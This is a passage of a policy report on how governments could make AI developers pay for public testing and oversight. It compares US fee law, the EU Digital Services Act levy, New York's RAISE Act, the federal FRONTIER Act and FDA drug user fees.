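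The Court based this on the difference between a fee and a tax. A fee is charged for a voluntary act, such as applying for a licence, that brings the payer a benefit other people don't get. A tax can be based solely on ability to pay, regardless of any benefit, and the power to tax belongs to Congress. The justices read the Act narrowly and so avoided deciding whether Congress could have given that power to the FCC.

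In the companion case, *FPC v. New England Power Co* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a charge that the Federal Power Commission had spread across the electricity industry in proportion to sales. The Court ruled that the Act allows charges only for specific services to specific companies, so the commission could not charge a utility that had brought no business before it that year. By the same reasoning, CAISI could not use the Act to charge a developer whose models it had not tested.

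Courts later tied the permitted charge to the agency's costs. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that an agency can't charge one company far more than another for essentially the same service just because it is larger or richer. This would rule out a sliding scale based on AI developers' size or wealth under the 1952 Act. An agency may recover the full cost of a specific service even if the public benefits incidentally, but it may not charge for work that serves a separate public interest. In the hypothetical example, the evaluator could probably charge the $1 million that a test adds to its costs. To recover any of its $60 million in fixed costs, it would have to show how much of that spending served the tested developers, so the lawful charge might be well below $4 million.

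Congress can allow much broader fees by passing a separate law. In 1985 it told the NRC to study annual charges for nuclear licensees, and it later authorised them. The power companies sued, but in 1988 a federal appeals court upheld a charge that covered general regulatory work as well as services to individual plants (*Florida Power & Light Company v. United States*). A year later the Supreme Court ruled in a pipeline case that Congress may let an agency recover such costs if Congress makes its intention clear. A levy on AI developers therefore seems legally possible in the United States with an act of Congress.

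Collecting a fee doesn't by itself give an agency the right to spend it. A law dating from 1849 requires officials to pay money they receive into the Treasury. If CAISI charged $4 million for a test under the 1952 Act, the money would go to the Treasury, and CAISI would have to pay for the test from its existing budget. It would lose money on every test, so the $3 million incentive in the example would disappear.

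Congress can make an exception and let the agency keep the fees, with or without a yearly vote on spending them. It can also let the agency hold a reserve for years when fees don't cover its costs. Without the yearly vote, though, Congress would have fewer occasions to examine the agency's work.

### The Digital Services Act fee

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission already charges the largest online platforms and search engines a levy for supervising them. It estimates the next year's costs, divides them by the number of services it supervises, and adjusts each service's share for the number of days it was covered and its average number of monthly users in the EU. The law caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income. A similar cap on an AI levy would exempt a developer that made a loss, however much testing its models needed.

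According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the levy raised €54.8 million in 2025 to pay for supervision in 2026, and every company paid by the deadline. The Commission's income did not depend on how many cases it opened. In 2025 it sent more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal proceedings against platforms and imposed its first fine under the Act, on X. At least in this case, a regulator was willing to punish a company in an industry that was paying for its own supervision.

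Forecasting the costs proved harder. The Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million on the supervision covered by the fee in 2025, but spent €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will account for the surplus of about €15.7 million when it estimates its costs for 2027. An AI evaluator would probably make similar mistakes in its first years, because people who can test advanced models are hard to recruit.

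The EU also pays for some public work itself. In 2025, its general budget paid €3.57 million for tasks such as monitoring national laws and writing general guidance. This was about 8% of the total cost, so companies still paid for most of the work, including much that benefits the public. The US Supreme Court would not have allowed agencies to charge companies for such public benefits under the 1952 Act.

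Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and in September 2025 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the Commission's decisions. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the court held that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act, rather than in decisions addressed to individual companies. A delegated act is a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block.

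The companies still had to pay. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that the court found no error in the obligation itself and that the Commission described the necessary change as a "formal correction". The court left the decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments become final, to give the Commission time to replace them. Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, so that period had not yet begun.

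By then, the European Commission listed eleven pending cases over the fees for 2023, 2024 and 2025, brought by companies including Google, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando. The newest cases concern user numbers and the use of a whole group's profits to calculate the fee, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

A levy on AI developers would lead to the same arguments. Google DeepMind belongs to a group that earns most of its money from other businesses, so a law would have to specify whether the group's whole revenue counts or only the part from AI, and how to separate AI revenue from the rest. An equal split would avoid that dispute, but in the example Elm would pay ten times as much as it would under a split by revenue.

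## AI laws and bills that make developers pay

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act makes frontier developers pay a levy to a state regulator, but the levy is not for testing their models. The act requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law on frontier AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's law has no such levy.

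Other American laws and bills mostly make developers pay private auditors instead. The European Union has given its officials the power to test models, but taxpayers pay for the testing.

### New York's levy

The levy falls on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share" (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

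The money goes to the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. DFS must charge developers "in pro rata shares" for what it spends administering the law, including "all direct and indirect costs". Indirect costs presumably include overheads such as rent and the department's lawyers' time.

However, the section does not specify what the "pro rata" (proportional) shares should be based on. DFS could charge every developer the same amount, or set the shares by revenue or by how much people in New York use each company's models. The choice could more than double the largest company's payment, as it did in the earlier example of five invented firms. The $500 million threshold is based on the revenue of the whole corporate group, but the section does not require DFS to use the same figure when it divides the costs.

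A California levy on companies that collect student-loan payments is more precise than Section 1428. It bases each company's share on its servicing activities in the state, according to Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022). The regulator also estimates its costs for the coming year and adds any deficit. Section 1428 has no rule on estimates, deficits or surpluses. All three will probably matter in the first years, as they have with the European Commission's fee for large platforms.

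If DFS charged developers for the staff time they used, a company that reported more incidents would pay more, which would give it a reason not to report doubtful cases. Splitting the costs equally or by revenue avoids this problem.

DFS can settle the question by regulation, because the law lets its AI office adopt rules to implement the Act. No such rule is known. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide that mentions an announcement of 17 November 2026, reminds developers about the payments but gives no amount or formula. Developers must register by 1 January, so they may well have to register before they know what they owe. DFS will presumably send bills later, since the law penalises failure to pay on time.

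DFS should publish its formula as a formal rule before it sends any bills. The European Commission lost to Meta and TikTok because it had not done this. New York courts would apply different law, but a company would have obvious grounds to challenge a large bill if DFS had never adopted a formula.

### How much developers might pay

The state budget includes $10.4 million for the Act's IT systems and staff, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, an article on the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua. This is the best available figure for the cost, but I would treat it with some caution because no budget document is known to confirm it. It is unclear whether DFS will recover all of it from developers, because the levy covers "operating expenses" and building a new IT system may count as an investment.

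If ten developers split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1 million. This is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. If the $10.4 million figure is right, New York plans to spend slightly more on handling developers' paperwork than Congress gives CAISI in a year to test models.

DFS has only just begun much of its work on the law, which it administers through a new unit, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The unit's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer whom Hochul named deputy director in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Existing DFS staff were already working on the law, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that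 more full-time staff would join DIGIT in the following weeks and months.

The penalties for not paying are mild. DFS can fine a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to register or correct false information. For an unpaid levy, it can demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean the debt itself or an additional penalty of the same size. The state attorney general can seek up to $3 million for a repeated violation, but the violations listed, such as missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents, do not include unpaid levies.

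The law bars a company from operating in New York if it hasn't paid, and such a ban would cost a developer far more than any fine. It is unclear how the state would enforce the ban. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work even against companies that fail to register. Most large developers will probably pay, because the levy costs them much less than a public dispute with the state.

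### What the levy can and can't pay for

The levy covers the cost of administering "the obligations imposed by this article", meaning the whole RAISE Act. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes it more narrowly, as a charge for administering the disclosure obligations. But the law's wording also includes the safety frameworks that developers must publish, their incident reports, and the summaries they must file, normally every three months, on the risks of using their own models internally.

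Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but only companies with revenue above $500 million pay the fee. New York therefore spares small developers the fee by making large ones cover the cost of overseeing them. The added cost is probably low, since few companies with little revenue train such expensive models.

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, DIGIT sets up a way for developers and the public to report incidents, reviews developers' incident reports, and may pass them to other agencies. It can also add requirements to report or publish more information. No clause gives it the power to test a model or demand access to one.

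In the law, DFS "assesses" developers only in the sense of charging them. *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, a press release from Governor Kathy Hochul's office about the signing in December 2025, promised an office that "will assess large frontier developers". Readers could easily take this to mean that the office would examine the companies or their models.

DFS could try to interpret the levy as covering some tests. The Act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so DFS might argue that testing a model sold to the public is a way to check its developer's claims. I find this argument weak because the developer could answer that the Act doesn't require anyone to undergo a test. DFS would also have to test the version with safeguards in place, which would limit what it could learn.

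The public will also see little of what developers report. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. From 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report with information about incidents, but it must combine the cases and omit the companies' names. The levy therefore helps pay for an office that will know far more about a developer's incidents than that developer's customers do.

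### A testing centre without a levy

New York plans to test AI systems, but with money from other sources. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit, The Paypers reports. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, the center's staff of 80 researchers will examine, for instance, whether people can manipulate a system into producing dangerous results.

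The centre started with $55 million. According to *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, $30 million was a gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP, and $25 million was capital from the state university system. None of it came from charges on developers.

This money may not last. IFP allowed $350,000 a year for each technical employee at CAISI. At that rate, 80 full-time researchers would cost $28 million a year, almost the whole gift. Many of them are probably academics whose universities already pay them, so the cost to the centre should be lower. The centre will still need money for its running costs in later years, and developers are an obvious source.

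Access is a bigger problem, because the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly (Engadget, *New York will independently test AI models*). It will not get unreleased models, or versions with the safeguards removed, unless a developer agrees to provide them. The levy wouldn't solve this, because a developer that has paid its share doesn't have to give the centre anything else.

The two could still become connected. DFS might hire the centre to review safety frameworks and add the cost to the levy, since such a review seems to be part of administering the law. Developers would then pay, through the state, for outside experts to check their safety plans. No such arrangement is known, and it would not pay for tests of the models themselves.

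In late October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill that would go further, known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments, according to *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). Under the bill, DIGIT could also limit the computing power that developers use, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

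Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fox-Sowell that the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had limited access and only a few days. State-licensed examiners could presumably demand more access and time. But their independence would also depend on who chose and paid them, which Fox-Sowell does not report. If the bill puts the licensing scheme in the same article of the law as the levy, developers would automatically pay for running the scheme.

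To reach well-funded companies that have not yet released a product, the bill would also change its coverage to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. Such companies may escape the present levy because they have almost no revenue, even if they are training some of the most capable models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Obernolte introduced in July 2026, borrows part of New York's approach. Section 4(k) would bar large frontier developers from developing or operating a frontier model unless they register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and pay a fee.

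The two registration schemes are so alike that the federal drafters probably started from New York's section 1428. Both, for example, require a list of owners and three contacts at each company. But the federal fee is much narrower. It would cover only the cost of administering "this subsection", which deals only with registration, while New York's levy covers the cost of administering the whole "article".

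The Under Secretary would have more expensive work to do, such as reviewing incident reports and licensing private assessors. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the department had published suitable methods, the Secretary would first have to prepare a technical assessment. That work would be close to what a public evaluator does, but the registration fee could not pay for it.

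Section 4(k) also doesn't allow the Under Secretary to keep the money. As with a fee for CAISI's tests under the 1952 Act, the income might go to the Treasury unless Congress provided otherwise. The penalties are $10,000 a day, higher than New York's, and apply to companies that register but don't pay.

The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. Some companies too small to pay New York's levy would therefore owe the federal fee. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, and raising them would leave fewer companies to share the cost.

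Most of what developers pay would go to private auditors. Section 4(c) requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. Whether the auditor is paid, and how much, may not depend on the results. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The two companies otherwise set the price themselves.

These audits would examine a developer's conduct and not necessarily its models. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully. The auditor would get access to the developer's records, staff and systems. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It would make the redactions itself and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

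Section 5 adds a more demanding assessment for developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hold back a bad report. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments, for instance after a serious incident.

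Section 5 has no clause on who pays the IVO. Since the developer retains the IVO, it would presumably pay a price the two agree on. The section also doesn't repeat the ban on payment that depends on results, but the Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and could include a ban in them. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, which may be hard for an organisation that earns most of its income from AI companies.

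Two of the bill's provisions seem meant to address this difficulty. IVOs would have to report where their money comes from, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on any threats to their independence. However, developers could still choose among licensed IVOs, and this choice may matter more than the size of the payment.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

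Illinois has enacted a law, SB 315, that will require independent audits of developers' safety compliance from the start of 2027, along with duties similar to California's, according to The Paypers. Developers presumably hire and pay the auditors. A company that operates in both New York and Illinois may then pay DFS to read its reports in New York and a private firm to audit it in Illinois, but neither payment would be for a government test.

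Two California bills from 2025 rely on private auditors, so neither would give money to a public evaluator. SB 813, as introduced, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state.

### Government testing without a fee

The European Union comes closest to combining a public evaluator with legal power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and appoint outside experts to help. The Commission can charge social networks for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no equivalent fee, so the evaluations depend on the EU's public budget.

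New York can make developers pay but can't make them hand over a model, while the EU can demand access to a model without charging for the test. Lawmakers can evidently grant either power without the other. The power to demand access would do more for testing than the power to charge, because taxes can fund tests, but a government that can't demand access needs the developer's consent.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to take part in an evaluation programme at the US Department of Energy before they could deploy their most advanced systems. Neither that bill nor the draft Great American AI Act is known to include a fee for developers. The British government is not known to have proposed a levy to fund AISI.

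| Law or bill | Who pays whom | For what | Who sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, section 1428 | Large developers pay DFS | Administering the law, with no power to test | DFS; no formula known |
| New York RAISE Act 2.0 (bill) | Unclear | State-licensed examiners | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), section 4(k) | Large developers pay the Under Secretary | Registration | The Under Secretary, to cover costs |
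| FRONTIER Act (bill), section 4(c) | Large developers pay private auditors | Yearly audit against the developer's own framework | Developer and auditor |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), section 5 | Very large developers presumably pay IVOs | Assessing whether safety measures are adequate | Presumably developer and IVO |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers presumably pay private auditors | Audit of safety compliance | Presumably developer and auditor |
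| EU AI Act | No developer fee; taxpayers pay | Evaluations by the AI Office | EU budget |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No developer fee known | Compulsory federal testing | Congress |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No developer fee known | CAISI's work | Congress |
| United Kingdom | No levy proposal known; taxpayers pay | AISI's work | Government and Parliament |

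## Medicines: fees in exchange for review deadlines

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug usually pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about $4.6 million to review its application. Congress introduced such fees in 1992, when companies often waited more than two years for approval. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), the industry pays for extra staff and the FDA promises to decide most applications by a deadline. The fees, extra staff and deadlines began at the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused the changes that followed.

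The FDA has charged the drug industry fees for more than thirty years, and researchers have studied what happened to its review speed, its other work and the safety of the drugs it approved. An AI evaluator would do a different job, though, since the FDA mostly checks data from trials that companies ran themselves.

### What companies pay

According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, a drug application that relies on clinical trials costs $4,600,753 in fiscal year 2027, and one that needs no new clinical data costs half as much. Once a drug is on the market, its maker also pays $416,857 a year for each version, such as a particular strength, up to a maximum of five versions, or about $2.1 million a year.

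The company pays the application fee when it applies, before the FDA decides. If the FDA turns the drug down, the company can resubmit it without paying again, so the FDA can't earn more by refusing a drug and reviewing it twice. The FDA refunds 75% of the fee if it finds an application too incomplete to review. Small businesses can get the fee waived for their first application, and drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt from it.

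Approving more drugs does little to raise the FDA's income, even though companies pay the yearly charge only on approved drugs. A formula in the law sets the total the fees should raise, and the FDA works out each charge from the number of applications and products it expects. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the base figure for 2027 at about $1.52 billion, almost 6% more than in 2026, yet the charge for an application fell by 1.7%. An extra approval therefore mostly lowers what other companies pay in later years, so the FDA has less financial reason to approve drugs than the patent office has to grant patents.

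By law, the yearly charges should bring in about 80% of the fee revenue and the application fees about 20%. PDUFA is therefore closer to a levy than to a per-test charge, although the application fee gets most of the attention. In BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, Steven Grossman, a consultant on drug regulation, said that the fee pays for quick reviews and more reviewers but does not buy approval.

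### What the FDA promises in return

The FDA sets out its performance targets in a commitment letter, which goes to Congress each time the fees are renewed. At first the main target was to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months. In 1997 the deadline fell to 10 months, while the deadline for priority drugs, which promise a large improvement in treatment, stayed at six, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). For entirely new drugs, the review period now starts after a two-month check that the application is complete, so the targets allow 12 months from submission for a standard decision and eight for a priority one.

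No law forces the FDA to meet these targets, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes. The FDA also doesn't have to refund the fee if it is late. The pressure to meet the targets comes mainly from the next renewal of the fee program, when the FDA has to explain its record to the companies and to Congress.

The FDA can meet a deadline either by approving the drug or by sending a "complete response letter", which lists the problems the company must fix before it can sell the drug. Suppose the FDA sends such a letter after 10 months, the company takes five months to reply, and the FDA approves the drug six months later. Approval has then taken 21 months, even though the FDA may have met every deadline.

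The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, objects in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that the FDA sends too many of these letters for drugs it later approves. Many concern problems at factories, which a company might fix within weeks. The FDA now proposes to give itself one three-month extension when a company is correcting problems found in an inspection, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The proposal makes sense if some refusals happen because the FDA has run out of time.

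Since 1997 the FDA has also had to meet deadlines for scheduling meetings with companies and answering various questions from them while they are still developing a drug. These meetings and answers can improve trials, because a company learns early what evidence the FDA will want, but they also take up the time of the people who review applications.

### The floor under public funding

Congress wanted the fees to add to taxpayers' money, not replace it. It therefore let the FDA collect and spend the fees only if the agency spent at least as much of its appropriation on drug reviews as it had in 1992, adjusted for inflation. In 1997 Congress changed the comparison year to 1997. Congress must also keep the FDA's total appropriation above a minimum, or the FDA loses the right to the fees.

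GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office, gives spending on reviews in the first ten years:

| Fiscal year | From fees | From the appropriation | Share from fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $0 | $120m | 0% |
| 1993 | $9m | $127m | 7% |
| 1997 | $84m | $148m | 36% |
| 2001 | $161m | $163m | 50% |
| 2002 (estimate) | $170m | $162m | 51% |

The floor seems to have worked for the reviews themselves. Between 1992 and 2001, spending from the appropriation rose by 36%, while consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter. But the fees grew much faster, so companies paid a growing share. A floor prevents a legislature from cutting its contribution, but it doesn't limit how much an agency comes to depend on the industry.

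Fees pay for about 65% of the FDA's work on human drugs, according to Maryanne Demasi's *From FDA to MHRA* (2022), an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*. RAPS reports that fees from drugs, medical devices and other products together supply about half of the FDA's total budget.

The FDA still depends on Congress's yearly spending bills. Its yearly fees are due on 1 October or after Congress passes an act that lets the FDA collect and spend them, whichever is later. During the federal shutdown in autumn 2025, the FDA couldn't accept new applications that required a fee. An AI evaluator funded the same way would also have to stop some of its work in a shutdown, even if every developer was ready to pay.

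### A five-year bargain

The FDA's right to collect the fees expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates the targets and the fees with the companies that pay. Congress then passes a law to put the agreement into effect. The current law expires on 30 September 2027.

The FDA also consults others, but much less. *PDUFA VIII*, the FDA's list of meetings about the next renewal, has 57 with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups, consumer groups and others. Many of the 57 were working sessions on narrow subjects, so the difference in influence is smaller than the difference in the number of meetings. But the other groups were giving their views, not negotiating as the companies were.

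At a negotiating session in December 2025, companies also presented a counterproposal to the FDA's plans for monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. They may have had good reasons, since they were being asked to pay for the monitoring, but a company can also gain if the FDA looks less closely at its drugs.

The FDA already had a proposed agreement to explain when it met consumer groups in April 2026. The minutes (FDA, 2026) record concerns about public health, transparency and independent researchers' access to data. In May, after the last negotiating session, patient and consumer groups asked whether the FDA would publish the changes it wanted in the law as well as its promises to industry. According to the FDA, officials agreed only to consider it.

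Companies too have a reason to settle before the renewal deadline, because they would wait longer for approvals if the fees lapsed. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* describes the renewal as legislation that Congress regards as "must pass", so members try to attach other reforms to it. In 2002 Congress put the renewal into a law on bioterrorism, according to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a guide by the biotechnology industry's trade group. To vote against the bargain with industry, members would have had to vote against protection from bioterrorism as well.

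The FDA's proposal for 2028 to 2032, published in August 2026, would keep the current targets for reviewing new drugs (Eglovitch, 2026, *PDUFA VIII*), and the main drug and biotechnology trade groups support it. The FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027 (Mondaq, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*). The Senate will have a Democratic majority by then, but a senior FDA official doesn't expect the midterm elections to affect the renewal (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

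Some of the proposed fee changes have little to do with the cost of a review. A company would pay half the application fee if its application included data from at least one early trial in the United States that began after 1 October 2027. At the current rate, this discount would be worth about $2.3 million. Only American companies would qualify for the small-business waiver. A government could likewise use a fee for AI tests to favour companies that trained their models domestically.

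The agreement would also set aside money to restore review staff to roughly their 2025 level, with adjustments for people the FDA has dismissed. Fees did not stop the administration from cutting the FDA's workforce in 2025, and they would not have protected CAISI's director either.

### Speed

Approvals became much faster after 1992, though the size of the change depends on the measure. The figures come from different sources and cover different groups of drugs, so they don't form a single series.

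| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time, reported by KFF Health News | 33 months (1991) | 19 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs, from GAO | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs with a new active ingredient, from GAO | 13 months (1998) | 20 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, biologics, from GAO | 32 months (1995) | 22 months (2001) |

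Biologics are medicines made from living organisms, such as vaccines. Their approval times went up and down, with a low of 12 months in 1997, because companies submitted so few of them. The third row shows that approvals of drugs with a new active ingredient, which are the most likely to surprise a reviewer, slowed by seven months while the FDA was working to tighter deadlines. This counts against the claim that deadlines speed everything up, but GAO counts all the time between the first application and approval, so extra rounds of review may explain much of the slowdown.

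Review times have since fallen, from an average of more than 29 months in 1992 to current medians of 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. These medians match the deadlines for new drugs. The FDA seems to take nearly as long as its deadlines allow, so the length of a review now depends heavily on the deadlines it agreed with the industry.

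The Chamber also points out that about 70% of new medicines reached patients abroad first in 1992, whereas about 70% now get their first approval in the United States. PDUFA probably helped, but companies also choose where to apply first, and high American drug prices give them a good reason to start in the United States.

### Safety monitoring and the FDA's other work

At first, Congress let the FDA spend the fees only on reviewing drugs for approval. The fees therefore brought drugs to market faster but did not pay for monitoring the patients who took them. Such monitoring matters because trials before approval often involve a few thousand patients, which is too few to reveal some rare side effects.

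Congress loosened the rule in 2002. The FDA planned to spend about $71 million in fees over five years on tracking side effects and other safety work. HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* reported that this would help double the number of staff who reviewed drugs after approval, to 200. The FDA could use the money only for newly approved drugs, and usually only for two years after approval. Congress removed this time limit in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

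Fees now help to pay for Sentinel, a system that searches health records for signs that a drug is causing harm. Congress took 15 years to fully correct the original restriction. An AI fee that covered only pre-deployment evaluation would leave a similar gap, since people often find new ways to misuse a model after its release.

The fees also affected parts of the FDA that received none of the money. GAO found that work outside the fee programme, such as regulating food and medical devices, got a smaller share of the FDA's total funds as drug reviews grew. A smaller share didn't necessarily mean less money, because the total budget had grown, but FDA officials described two pressures that did take money from other work.

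One pressure was the floor, which required the FDA to keep raising what it spent on drug reviews from its appropriation in order to keep the right to collect fees. The FDA had trouble measuring this spending precisely, and exceeded the minimum by 3% to 10% in seven of the first nine years, perhaps because falling short would have meant losing that right. The other pressure was that, according to those officials, the FDA's appropriations did not cover staff pay rises from 1994 to 2001. It paid for them by spending less on other activities.

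A spending floor can take money away from an agency's other work. Suppose an agency has an appropriation of $100 million and must spend at least $40 million on reviews, with that floor rising by 3% a year. If the appropriation stays at $100 million for five years, the floor reaches $46.4 million. The money for everything else falls from $60 million to $53.6 million, and inflation reduces what that buys. If Congress set a similar floor for CAISI's funding but gave NIST no more money, NIST would have to take the money for CAISI from its other laboratories.

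Even drug reviews did not benefit in every way. The FDA increased its review staff by 77%, from about 1,300 to about 2,300, between 1993 and 2001. Yet GAO found that the shorter deadlines and extra promises of 1997 had increased reviewers' workload and may have contributed to less training and more resignations. Most of the scientific occupations involved in drug reviews lost staff at a higher rate than the same occupations in other federal health agencies. The multitask model predicts something like this, since late reviews are easier to count than missed training.

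### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

GAO found that safety problems had led companies to withdraw 1.56% of the drugs the FDA approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34% of those it approved from 1997 to 2000. Peter Lurie of the consumer group Public Citizen cited the increase as support for his group's long-standing criticism of the fees in a statement, *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*.

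These rates correspond to only two withdrawals out of 128 drugs in the first period and seven out of 131 in the second. With counts that small, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about one time in ten. When GAO compared the eight years before the fees with the eight years after, the rate rose only from 3.10% to 3.47%. The FDA said this was not a real increase.

Counting withdrawals has other problems. Doctors and patients had used some of the withdrawn drugs incorrectly, and others had side effects too rare for trials to detect. The count also excludes drugs that stay on sale with a severe warning. Drugs approved in 2000 had been on the market for only a year or two when GAO counted, so the rate for the later period might have risen further.

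Lurie also cited a 1998 survey in which FDA reviewers said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years. Disagreement between a reviewer and a manager doesn't prove that the manager was wrong. Without a similar survey from before 1992, we also can't tell whether such disagreements had become more common.

#### Approvals just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied when the FDA approved drugs with new active ingredients from 1950 onwards. After PDUFA introduced review deadlines, approvals began to bunch in the last weeks before them. They then checked whether drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

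They did. The odds that a company would withdraw the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high, and the odds that the manufacturer would stop selling at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high. These events are rare, so the estimates were imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could have been modest or very large.

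All the drugs with deadlines went through a system that charged fees, so the fees themselves can't easily explain why the ones approved just before a deadline did worse. The obvious explanation is that reviewers who were short of time approved some drugs before settling their doubts.

But drugs approved just before a deadline could be riskier even if nobody rushed, because reviewers may finish easy applications early and take all the available time on those with worrying data. Drugs approved just after a deadline help to test this explanation, because they are probably difficult cases too. If difficulty were the whole explanation, they should have had at least as many problems as drugs approved just before.

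The FDA disputed the findings, as Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported at the time. In a letter to the journal a few months later, FDA staff said the researchers had made errors in their data. When the staff repeated the analysis with the agency's own records, they found no statistically significant link between approval before a deadline and later safety problems. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and got smaller estimates but maintained that the pattern was real.

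I would therefore not rely on the figure of 5.5. The FDA had better records but also a reason to defend its approvals. With so few withdrawals, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that deadlines are harmless.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees of outside experts suggested that deadlines cut into the discussion late in a review, when officials decide what to do about remaining risks and what to tell doctors. This may help explain the safety problems and makes it more plausible that deadlines contributed to them, although the researchers still couldn't assign drugs to deadlines at random.

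#### Adverse reactions and life-years

In *The Risk We Bear* (2008), the economist Mary Olson instead measured harm by counting reports of serious reactions to new drugs, which are much more common than withdrawals. After she adjusted for other differences between the drugs, those that the FDA had reviewed faster had more of these reports, including reports of reactions that led to hospital stays or deaths.

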